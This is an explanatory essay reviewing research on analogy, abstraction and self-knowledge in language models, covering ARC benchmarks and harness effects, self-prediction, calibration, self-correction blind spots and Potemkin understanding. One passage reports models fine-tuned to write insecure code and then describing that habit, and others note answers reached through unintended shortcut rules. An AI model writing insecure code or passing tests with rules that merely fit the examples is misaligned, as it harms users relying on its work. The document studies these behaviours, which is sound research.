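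But the proofs are not controlled tests of retrieval. OpenAI's staff gave the Navier–Stokes agents the most obvious comparison, the earlier result on the Euler equations, and outsiders cannot easily tell which other comparisons the agents found themselves.

The tumour experiment is a better basis for a test, because the experimenter controls what the solver has read and whether it gets a hint. Repeating it exactly on a current language model would prove nothing, since psychology textbooks explain both the problem and its solution. The test would need a new problem and a new story that suggests the solution, placed among many stories that don't.

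## Experiments with puzzles whose rules must be discovered

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that reveal much less about their rules than letter puzzles do. In a letter puzzle, the solver at least knows that the order of an alphabet matters. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and then one more "before" grid. The solver has to work out the rule from the pairs and produce the missing "after" grid.

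### Rules from a few examples

In a very small puzzle of this kind, a row of red, yellow and light blue squares changes to a single yellow square. A row of blue, blue, grey, blue and blue squares changes to a single grey square. What should a row of green, pink and brown squares change to? The rule is to keep only the middle square, so the answer is a single pink square.

The two pairs differ in colour and length, so the solver has to find a relation they share and apply it to the third row. This is why people treat the puzzles as tests of abstraction. Chollet designed them to require only ideas that are close to innate in people, such as objects, numbers and simple geometry, and withheld some puzzles so that nobody could train on them.

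For several years the puzzles were very hard for AI. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry in a 2024 competition solved about 54%. A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 then solved 88% of a different hidden set, while people averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set. The original benchmark is now called ARC-AGI-1, and the ARC Prize foundation runs it along with a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first and 95.8% on the second.

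### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can produce a correct grid without finding the intended rule. Beger, Melanie Mitchell and their colleagues therefore asked models to state their rule in words as well as give the grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler problems built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) describes an early test in which GPT-4 solved only 25% of them.

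Language models usually receive these puzzles as text, with a number for each colour. The small puzzle above would look like this:

| Before | After |
| --- | --- |
| `2 4 8` | `4` |
| `1 1 5 1 1` | `5` |
| `3 6 9` | ? |

On a real ConceptARC puzzle about the middle colour, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different rule. Its rule was to find the rarest numbers in the row and, if there were several, take the second smallest. That fits both pairs in the table and gives the right answer, 6, but it depends on the size of the numbers, which should not matter because they are only labels for the colours. If the green and pink squares changed places, the row would be `6 3 9` and the middle number would be 3, but Claude's rule would still give 6.

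The team sorted the stated rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that were wrong. These are the results for models that could also run code:

| | Correct grids, text | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, images | Intended rules, images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
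| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who saw only images, got 73% of the grids right on their first attempt. About 7% of their correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, and roughly another 19% came with a rule too unclear to classify. Excluding the unclear ones raises the 7% to 9%, which is still less than half of Claude's figure.

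o3 slightly outscored people on text while relying much more often on rules that would fail on a new version of the puzzle. But people never saw the puzzles as numbers, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts if they did. The models' rules also varied from run to run. When the team gave each model 48 of the problems three times, the rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. A model that finds the intended idea on one attempt and a shortcut on the next has the ability but uses it unreliably.

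A model might also state one rule and use another. The stated rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases the team checked, so it is a reasonable guide, but it can't show how the model produced the grid.

When the puzzles were presented as images, the models' grid scores understated their ability to abstract. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. When o3 stated the intended rule, its grid was still wrong about half the time, and Gemini's was wrong about four fifths of the time. The models often misread the images, and the team found visual errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's.

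Beger and colleagues also tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on a counterfactual version of the original puzzles that replaced the ten digits with symbols such as `!` and `&`. Its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. They suspect that training on ARC puzzles made the model depend on the usual digits. That is plausible, but the symbols may also split into tokens less neatly than digits do, making the grid harder to read.

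### Applying the rule every time

One or two test grids are too few to show whether a model has found a sound rule or one that happens to work on those grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts and gave each puzzle ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight open-weight language models they tested, got at least one grid right on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%.

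A solver that found the right rule for a puzzle and applied it perfectly would get all ten grids right. If Qwen instead had an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right, matching its average accuracy, it would get all ten right on about 1% of puzzles. Its results fall between these extremes. Qwen may have found rules that cover only some cases, or found the right rule and made mistakes when writing out the grid, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. It did well on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83%) and badly on those that required counting (33%) or judging whether objects were the same or different (36%).

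A small network without a language model's general knowledge can also do well on these puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues trained one from scratch, with about 18 million adjustable weights. It got 18% of the test grids right with three examples per puzzle and 77% with 24, which was more than any of the language models got with three. A high score on these puzzles is therefore better evidence of general ability when the solver has had few examples and no practice on similar puzzles.

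### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with 135 small games. At each step, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player isn't told the rules, the goal or which cells belong to the same object, so it has to try actions to find out what they do, guess what counts as winning, and use what it learns on the next level.

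Models receive the grid as text, which hides its layout as it did with Sotala's sliding puzzle.

The score measures efficiency by comparing the number of actions a player takes on each level with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. A score of 100% means matching or beating that baseline on every level, so a player who wins but takes many extra actions can score badly. At least two people without special training had solved each game, but OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

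Current models at first did far worse than that. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 recorded games. AI tools compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy, and a person checked the findings.

The most common failure was identifying what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus had identified by the fourth step that one button rotated a bucket, and by the sixth that another dipped it in paint. But it never combined these facts into a plan to turn the bucket the right way and then dip it to copy the target pattern.

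The models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and wasted its actions testing that idea. It did make an analogy, but a bad one based on a superficial resemblance.

In other games, a model won a level without understanding why. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, but Opus kept relying on the same theory and never recovered. This looks like weak self-monitoring, since a player that checked why it had won might have caught the mistake.

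ARC Prize also found that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but kept considering others. In a game based on reflection, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect and then moved on to ideas based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

### What the models could remember

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The result puzzled OpenAI's researchers because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness.

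After every action, the harness discarded the private reasoning Sol had written before answering. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so about 40 frames would fill that space even at one character per cell.

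OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning and used compaction, which means that when the conversation grew too long, the earlier part was summarised instead of deleted. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

This casts some doubt on the spring diagnosis. A model that loses its reasoning after each move might well keep returning to Tetris and Pong because it no longer has its reasons for rejecting them. GPT-5.5's drifting may have happened for this reason, although ARC Prize studied its reasoning in a special mode that asked for fuller explanations.

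ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A common harness shows how models perform under the same limits, while OpenAI's shows what Sol can do in the conditions its developers designed it for.

A harness can also supply a method. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% with this harness, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 99%. These scores are somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues replayed games with scores below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result. Even so, a model that succeeds with this method must be able to form and revise theories of a new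 game. In the official harness, it lacked either the information to do so or the habit of doing it without being told.

Models also improved without such help. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% and translated some of the games into algebra, including equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

### Astra's two scores

On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra on the same unpublished games. The model scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which carried forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% in a "provider adapter", which preserved its earlier reasoning state and used compaction.

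Those two scores come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. The fuller results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Only its own notes | Reasoning state preserved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At the same effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 60 percentage points. Extra effort helped Astra a great deal when it had only its notes, but hardly at all when it had its earlier reasoning. Perhaps Astra used much of the extra thinking to rederive what it had already worked out.

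Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It recorded the games in its own compressed notation. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces one note, which begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)" and then lists the lengths of the game's moving parts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, was impressed that Astra built symbolic models of the games, but thought the key question was how robust this ability would be elsewhere.

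In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Ana Maria Constantin (2026) rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, since those scores come from different harnesses. But the headline goes too far, because the score in the standard harness also rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September. The model had become much better at these games, and the adapter raised the score further.

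In the annual results ARC Prize announced on 4 December, the strongest models scored close to 100% when they kept their reasoning state. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the standard harness, 81.2%, and ARC Prize lists its highest score as 97.72%. These results are strong evidence against the idea that current models cannot discover the rules of an unfamiliar game, although developers may have trained them on similar games.

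### Memory, self-monitoring or the harness

Astra had the same weights in both September tests, so the gap cannot come from an ability the model had in only one of them. In that sense, the harness caused the gap. But this doesn't explain what the adapter provided that Astra could not produce itself.

The poor results may simply have been due to memory. Someone who forgot all their thinking after every move of a game, and had only a few notes, would play worse without being any worse at analogy or at noticing mistakes. The system that won the best-paper prize in the December competition fits this explanation. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, and let it search that record with code.

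Self-monitoring could matter too, because writing useful notes requires judging what one will need later and won't be able to work out again. GPT-6.2 Astra slightly outscored Fable 5.2 on their best results but came 11 points behind it in the standard harness. Fable may be better at choosing what to write down, or the difference may come from training, since OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view and a harness that removes it puts them in unfamiliar conditions.

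The answer depends partly on what the preserved reasoning contains. It may include facts about the game, such as "The blue block opens the door", which take only ordinary memory to keep. It may also include observations about the player's own attempts, such as "Treating this as Breakout has failed twice", and using those to change course is self-monitoring. The adapter preserves both kinds of thought together, in a form that ARC Prize calls opaque, so we can't tell from the scores which kind helped. Neither test requires introspective access, because retained reasoning comes back to the model as part of the conversation.

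Constantin points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That setting should leave little or no private reasoning to preserve, so most of the score must come from something else, perhaps compaction or a fuller record of the game. The adapter changed several things at once, and OpenAI's July test likewise gave only a combined score for its two changes.

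*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system whose records are easier to inspect. It runs a compressed open-weight model on a single graphics card. As each agent plays, it keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the theories it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. The list of rejected theories works much like Metacat's log of its failures, since it can stop the agent from retrying a wrong idea. But Frieder credits the score to many choices working together and doesn't isolate the effect of that list.

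To separate memory from self-monitoring, an experimenter would have to delete a model's record of its own failed theories but keep the facts about the game, then do the reverse.

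## Experiments on statements about oneself and knowledge of oneself

The ARC-AGI-3 scores cannot separate what a model knew about a game from what it knew about its own attempts. Other experiments test self-reference more directly, by checking whether models can handle self-describing sentences, predict their own answers, describe habits they picked up in training, and notice when they are wrong.

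These experiments examine only what a model writes, so a model's true statement about itself may just reflect general knowledge about language models. The most informative experiments therefore compare the model with an outsider, usually a second model that has the same evidence.

### Sentences that describe themselves

The main test of linguistic self-reference borrows part of its name from Hofstadter's *I Am a Strange Loop*. For the test, Thrush, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *I am a Strange Dataset*, wrote 200 pairs of statements. The two statements in a pair begin in the same way, but one ending makes the statement true and the other makes it false:

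- The number of words in this sentence is nine. (True)
- The number of words in this sentence is eight. (False)

The unfinished sentence has eight words, so a solver that counts only those will choose the false ending, "eight", but any one-word ending brings the total to nine. In every pair, the false ending would be true if the statement referred only to its own beginning, so a solver has to take account of the answer it is about to give.

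Thrush and colleagues measured which ending each model gave a higher probability, and also asked the model to judge whether each completed statement was true. Guessing would score 50% on either task. People recruited online scored 89% or 93% on the judgements, depending on how the team calculated the score. Most of the 14 models did little better than guessing. GPT-4, which could be tested only on the judgements, scored between 59% and 66%.

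A low score could mean that a model has trouble with self-reference, or only that it is bad at counting words. To find out which, the team rewrote 95 of the pairs so that one sentence made the claim about another sentence. Most models still scored near 50%, so their trouble was not specific to self-reference. GPT-4 did 12 percentage points better on the rewritten pairs when it had to answer immediately without worked examples, a difference that chance would not easily explain. Under the other conditions, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. It was only one point when GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning.

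So there is only a little evidence that GPT-4 found self-reference itself difficult. One of its mistakes shows how a simpler weakness could be responsible. GPT-4 was given a sentence in which nearly every word appears twice in a row, and it accepted the claim that all of the words are repeated, although the last two, "are repeated", appear only once. It made the same mistake when the claim was in a separate sentence.

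The models' scores by topic also suggest a more ordinary cause, which is difficulty with letters and counting. On average, the models scored 61% on questions about whether a sentence contained something, such as a verb, but only 52% on questions about arithmetic or parts of words, and 48% on questions about where a word came in the sentence. Models receive text as tokens rather than individual letters, and counting is hard for a model that has to answer immediately.

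GPT-4 was sometimes right for the wrong reason. For example, one statement says that the digit "1" appears in it "exactly 1 plus one times". GPT-4 correctly answered "true", since the digit appears twice, but it had counted one digit and one use of the word "one".

Nobody seems to have published scores on this test for models from 2025 or 2026. In February 2026, *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) still cited the near-chance results from 2024. Two months later, *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) listed the understanding of self-referential sentences among the questions researchers had not yet studied properly.

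Current models can write out a count or run a program to check it, so they would probably do much better. The test should still be usable, because Thrush and colleagues encrypted the examples to keep them out of training data. But a high score would be evidence of skill with language, not of self-knowledge.

### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tests a model with questions about itself. A typical question presents a prompt and asks what the second character of the model's reply would be. The model has to answer without first writing the reply.

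The experiment compares how well two models, A and B, predict A's replies. The researchers first record how A replies to many prompts, then train both models on these records to predict features of the replies. Then they ask both models how A would reply to new prompts. If an observer could learn everything relevant from A's past behaviour, B should do as well as A, and perhaps better if B is the more capable model.

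Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same records of Llama's behaviour, was correct 31.8% of the time. Binder and colleagues then trained a model to behave differently, without training it to predict the new behaviour. Its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour, so it wasn't just repeating memorised facts about how it used to behave.

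The likely explanation is what Binder and colleagues call self-simulation. To predict the second character of its reply, a model could start working out the reply and then pick out the character. B cannot work out that reply as accurately because its weights are different. Self-simulation would also explain why the method failed for longer replies, because a model might work out one word internally before it answers but could hardly compose a whole story internally.

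A reader raised this point in the LessWrong discussion *llms can learn about themselves by introspection*, objecting that the reply and the prediction might simply come from very similar processing. A member of the research team agreed that this was quite possible and said they were not claiming the models did anything "very self-aware". The team member added that it is easy to design experiments in which models have no advantage in predicting themselves.

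Self-simulation gives a model an advantage that outsiders lack, so general knowledge about language models doesn't explain the result. But self-simulation is still self-modelling, not introspective access. Someone can predict how they would answer a quiz question by answering it silently, but this tells them nothing about how their mind produced the answer. Binder and colleagues call such self-prediction introspection because they define the word more broadly, as knowledge that comes from internal states and not from training data.

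It is also unclear whether B was a fair competitor. GPT-4o might be bad at predicting Llama simply because the two models learned from different data and differ in many other ways. A fairer competitor would be almost identical to A.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) made this kind of comparison in tests of 21 open models. Some of the models differed only in the random weights they started training from, so they have almost the same knowledge but no access to each other's internal computations.

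The method compares two ways of finding out which of two sentences a model prefers. For "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", researchers can measure the probability the model assigns to each sentence, or they can ask it which is better English. If the model uses its own probabilities when it answers, its answers should match them more closely than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

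A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models usually identified the better sentence, whether measured by their answers or by their probabilities, so they understood the questions. Their answers seem to have come from knowledge of grammar rather than from the probabilities that guide their own writing.

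A second experiment asked models which of two words better continued a text. Some texts were nonsense or random strings of words. On ordinary texts, a model's answers and its probabilities might agree simply because both are correct, but nonsense has no correct continuation. Again, the models showed no special knowledge of themselves.

This is good evidence that models do not consult their own probabilities by default, but weaker evidence that they can't. A model with access to its probabilities might not use them when asked which sentence is better English, because the question is not about the model. Song and colleagues also did not train the models to predict themselves, whereas Binder and colleagues did. Song and colleagues allow that larger, closed models might give a different result.

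The two studies are therefore compatible. Perhaps a model can learn to predict its short replies by simulating them but doesn't use this ability when asked about grammar. Repeating Binder and colleagues' competition with a model B nearly identical to A would show how much of A's advantage came from the differences between the models.

### Describing trained habits

In experiments from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues asked models to describe a habit of their own rather than predict a single reply. They first trained the models on examples of a particular behaviour, such as writing insecure computer code, without including any description of it. Afterwards the models could describe the behaviour, and one wrote, "The code I write is insecure."

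This looks like self-knowledge, since the model had to draw a general statement about itself from many separate examples. But Song and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. The text the model first learned from may already have linked insecure code with statements about producing dangerous code. Training on insecure code would then make such statements more likely too.

On that explanation, the statement is true and training caused it, but the model never examined its own behaviour. It learned to write like a certain kind of programmer, and it describes itself as such a programmer might. A better test would use a habit that nobody has written about, such as always choosing the option with an even number of letters. If a model could describe that habit without seeing examples of it in the prompt, an existing association would be a much less likely explanation.

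Even then, the model might be describing a tendency stored in its weights without observing its internal state at the time. To tell which, an experiment must change that state directly, as concept injection does.

General knowledge explains some self-descriptions much more easily. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which calls the overall evidence mixed, describes experiments that gave models instructions such as "focus on focus itself". The models reliably claimed to have subjective experiences, and their accounts were very similar. Their training text includes a lot of writing about meditation and consciousness, so similar prompts could easily produce similar accounts. Researchers also have no record to check these claims against, whereas they can compare a model's prediction of its next reply with the actual reply.

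### Knowing what one knows

For most users, it matters more whether a model can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Researchers call a model well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For instance, if it gives 100 answers with 70% confidence in each, about 70 should be right.

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to estimate whether they knew the answer to a question before answering it. The models did this fairly well, but their estimates were less reliable on new kinds of task.

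How a question is presented also matters. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, another LessWrong post, compares difficult science questions with factual questions. The science questions were originally multiple-choice and the factual ones needed short written answers, so a difference between the two could have come from the subject or the format. To separate these, the experiment removed the options from the science questions and added plausible wrong options to the factual ones.

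The format mattered more. Models were better at judging what they knew when they could see the possible answers, which suggests that they relied on recognising the right one. This is a real kind of self-assessment, but it doesn't help much in ordinary use, because people rarely give a chatbot four possible answers with their question.

Good calibration also doesn't prove that a model has any access to itself. Almost any language model is more likely to know the capital of France than the birthplace of a minor medieval bishop. A model could therefore set its confidence by how obscure a question seems, using the same general knowledge an outsider would use. To rule this out, researchers would have to check whether a model's confidence predicts its errors better than another model's confidence does.

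Variengien found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 estimated similar scores for themselves, which fits this suspicion, since each might have been describing a typical current model. But calibration on single questions is a different skill from estimating one's overall ability, so a model that does poorly at one may still do well at the other.

### Missing an error in one's own text

A model can also have the knowledge to correct an error and still leave it in place. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same error in two places. In one version, a user asks what 1 + 1 is and suggests 3, and the model points out the mistake. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter writes "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply. The model can then continue, but it often stops without correcting the error.

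The benchmark has 286 very easy questions with planted errors, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted errors, and 448 problems with real errors from solutions that language models had written. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but only 20% of the time after an error in its own reply, its blind spot would be 1 − 20/80, or 75%. A score of 0% would mean that the location of the error made no difference. (This measure is narrower than "blind spot" in the general sense used so far.)

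Fourteen open models without reasoning training averaged 64.5%. Two closed models on which the experiment could be run, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, scored 52.5% and 41.4%.

Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with, and some did slightly better with errors in their own replies. The table gives the share of problems that models solved after an error in their own reply:

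| Model | Without reasoning | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

The two Qwen3 models are especially informative because each can run with its reasoning mode on or off, using the same weights. Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors with the mode off and 89.4% with it on. The model could therefore correct most of these errors, but it rarely did so without a prompt or a change of mode.

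Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to teach models how to answer. These are mostly polished answers, which don't show mistakes being made and then corrected. In several common training sets, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on", while in two large sets of reasoning examples the medians were 30 and 170. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Almost none of these examples were about mathematics, but the model improved on mathematics problems too, so it must have learned a general habit of correction.

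Reasoning training doesn't remove the blind spot on every kind of problem. A small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had almost no blind spot on the problems with real errors, but its blind spot on the very easy questions was still 49%. For a larger version, it was 11%.

The planted errors may also exaggerate the problem. Most of them were not the model's own mistakes, and a model may continue the text at the start of its reply rather than question it. Tsui therefore also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. As Tsui points out, the 64.5% is thus not an estimate of how often models overlook mistakes in ordinary use.

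The success of "Wait" calls for similar caution because every answer in the benchmark contained an error. The scores therefore do not measure how often the word would lead a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Good self-monitoring also requires knowing when to stop and check, and here the experimenter decided that for the model.

The self-monitoring in these results doesn't require introspective access, because the error is in the text, where anyone can read it. The models without reasoning training did better when they read the error as outsiders. This is one reason a harness can improve an agent by sending its work to a second copy of the same model for criticism.

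### Defining a concept without using it correctly

GPT-4o could explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to complete a poem in that scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme, but it recognised this when asked about the result.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, collected many failures like this and named them after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. They argue that if a person defines a haiku correctly on an exam, a teacher can reasonably assume that the person will recognise one, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will give the wrong definition and also write incorrect haiku. If language models misunderstand concepts in other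 ways, we may learn little about them from the same exam.

The team chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Seven models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the team asked it to classify examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. The models failed 40% of both the production and editing tasks. They got about 27% of the classifications wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

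Mancoridis and colleagues then tested whether models' answers were consistent. They asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate conversation whether the result fitted the concept. In a broader test, a model wrote and answered new questions related to one it had already got right, then graded the answers. They included some deliberately wrong answers so that a model could not do well by marking every answer correct.

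The published scores double the error rates so that guessing counts as 1. The table below gives the ordinary rates:

| Model | Misclassified examples | Disagreed about its own example | Graded an answer wrongly or inconsistently |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 | 24.5% | 30.5% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 6.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini | not tested | 1.5% | 33% |

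The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini hardly ever contradicted themselves about their own examples. But they did no better than the other models on the broader grading test, and R1 was only slightly better than V3 at classifying examples. A model can be consistently wrong, so removing the contradictions does not necessarily remove the misunderstanding.

One question in the grading test was about two people, one of whose father had a grandfather who was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. The model correctly answered that the two were third cousins, but it still failed because it did not agree with that answer when grading it.

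The claim that people do not fail in these ways needs more support. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they don't report testing people on the same tasks. Writing in a poetic form can be much harder than defining it. For example, many people who know that a Shakespearean sonnet is in iambic pentameter would struggle to write a good line of it.

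The team also anticipated the objection that one correct definition is not enough to show understanding, so they required models to classify several examples correctly as well, and then asked ten more questions about the concept. The extra requirement improved the results only modestly. However, getting all ten right is a strict standard. A model that answered each question correctly 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time, if its errors were independent.

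These results are weaker evidence about self-reference than they might seem. In the consistency test, the model sees its example in a new conversation and has no memory of writing it. The test therefore compares two uses of a concept and doesn't require the model to know anything about itself. GPT-4o's rhyme is more relevant, because the model could recognise the failure but did not do so while writing. Like Tsui's results, this suggests that the model was able to check its work but checked it too little.

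### Doubt and checking in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out much of their work, so researchers can look for self-monitoring in the text. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) collected about 192,000 pieces of reasoning from 18 models. They also recorded people thinking aloud about 30 problems, producing 1,346 transcripts, and gave the same problems to 15 of the models. GPT-4.1 then marked where each text showed any of 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step, going back, or judging one's own ability.

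Every element that people used also appeared somewhere in the models' reasoning, and most appeared more often there, even after adjusting for length. People showed more of only two elements, attention to the situation and self-awareness.

People and models differed most clearly in how they responded to less structured problems. A school word problem has a definite answer, but a problem about how to handle a difficult situation may have several reasonable ones. On the less structured problems, people checked their reasoning about as much as on the structured ones, and they paid slightly more attention to their goals and their own limits. Models did less of all three. Li and colleagues suggest that this comes from training. Developers often reward models for answers that a computer can verify, so a model may learn to check its work mainly on such problems.

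When models got an answer wrong, their reasoning contained 71% less checking of individual steps than when they got it right. Skipping the checks may have caused the errors, or the problems they got wrong may have been harder to check. The models' reasoning read almost as smoothly when their answers were wrong as when they were right. People's reasoning became noticeably less coherent when they were failing, so a reader could often tell that something was wrong.

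However, more self-awareness in the text does not mean better reasoning. People expressed more of it when they were wrong, for example by saying they were not good at this type of problem, so it can be a sign that someone is struggling.

The comparison has other weaknesses. People speaking aloud leave many steps unsaid, and a model's written reasoning may omit some of what it computes. GPT-4.1's labels are also debatable. In a problem about a close friend who takes a day or two to answer messages, it counted it as self-awareness when a participant said that prompt replies mattered to them. That remark is about the participant's feelings, which is different from noticing a gap in one's reasoning. A model has no friend whose slow replies could hurt it, so it might score lower on this measure even if it monitored its reasoning equally well.

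Li and colleagues also tried to change how the models reasoned. They identified sequences of elements that were common in successful attempts, turned them into instructions, and placed these before new problems. For a dilemma, the instructions were to identify the conflicting positions, think of possible resolutions, and work out the consequences of each. The five strongest models in this experiment improved by 9.7 percentage points on the least structured problems and by 18.8 points on dilemmas. The weakest five became slightly worse overall, perhaps because following a plan while solving a problem was too hard for them.

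The stronger models seem to have had this ability but not to have used it unless told to. The gain on dilemmas is harder to interpret because dilemmas have no agreed answer. GPT-4.1 graded each response by comparing it with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the instructions may partly have taught the models to write answers that another language model would rate highly.

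## What goes on inside a model when it makes an analogy

A model's output rarely shows why it failed to use an ability it has. Correct answers can be just as hard to interpret. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 solved the puzzle about the middle colour with a rule that had nothing to do with position.

A model may get an analogy right by using the shared relation or by relying on surface likeness. Looking inside the network can help tell which, because the two should leave different traces in the numbers it computes. A wrong answer may mean that the model never found the relation, or that it found the relation but didn't apply it.

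This work needs access to a model's internal activity, so researchers use open models such as Llama and Qwen. Nobody outside the companies that built GPT-6 and Claude can repeat it on those models. A complete account of how modern transformers make analogies is a broad open problem, according to *Feature Resemblance* (2026).

### Heads that track roles instead of words

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and neurons. An attention head brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and each head selects that information in its own way. Neurons are the individual units in the next part of the layer, which processes each position separately.

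Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied the heads of Llama3-70B with puzzles like this one:

*cat pen cat*
*hat cup hat*
*sky fox* ?

The third word repeats the first, so the answer is *sky*. In other puzzles the third word repeated the second, which would make the answer *fox*. The words were random, so associations between them were no help. The model got 95% of the puzzles right.

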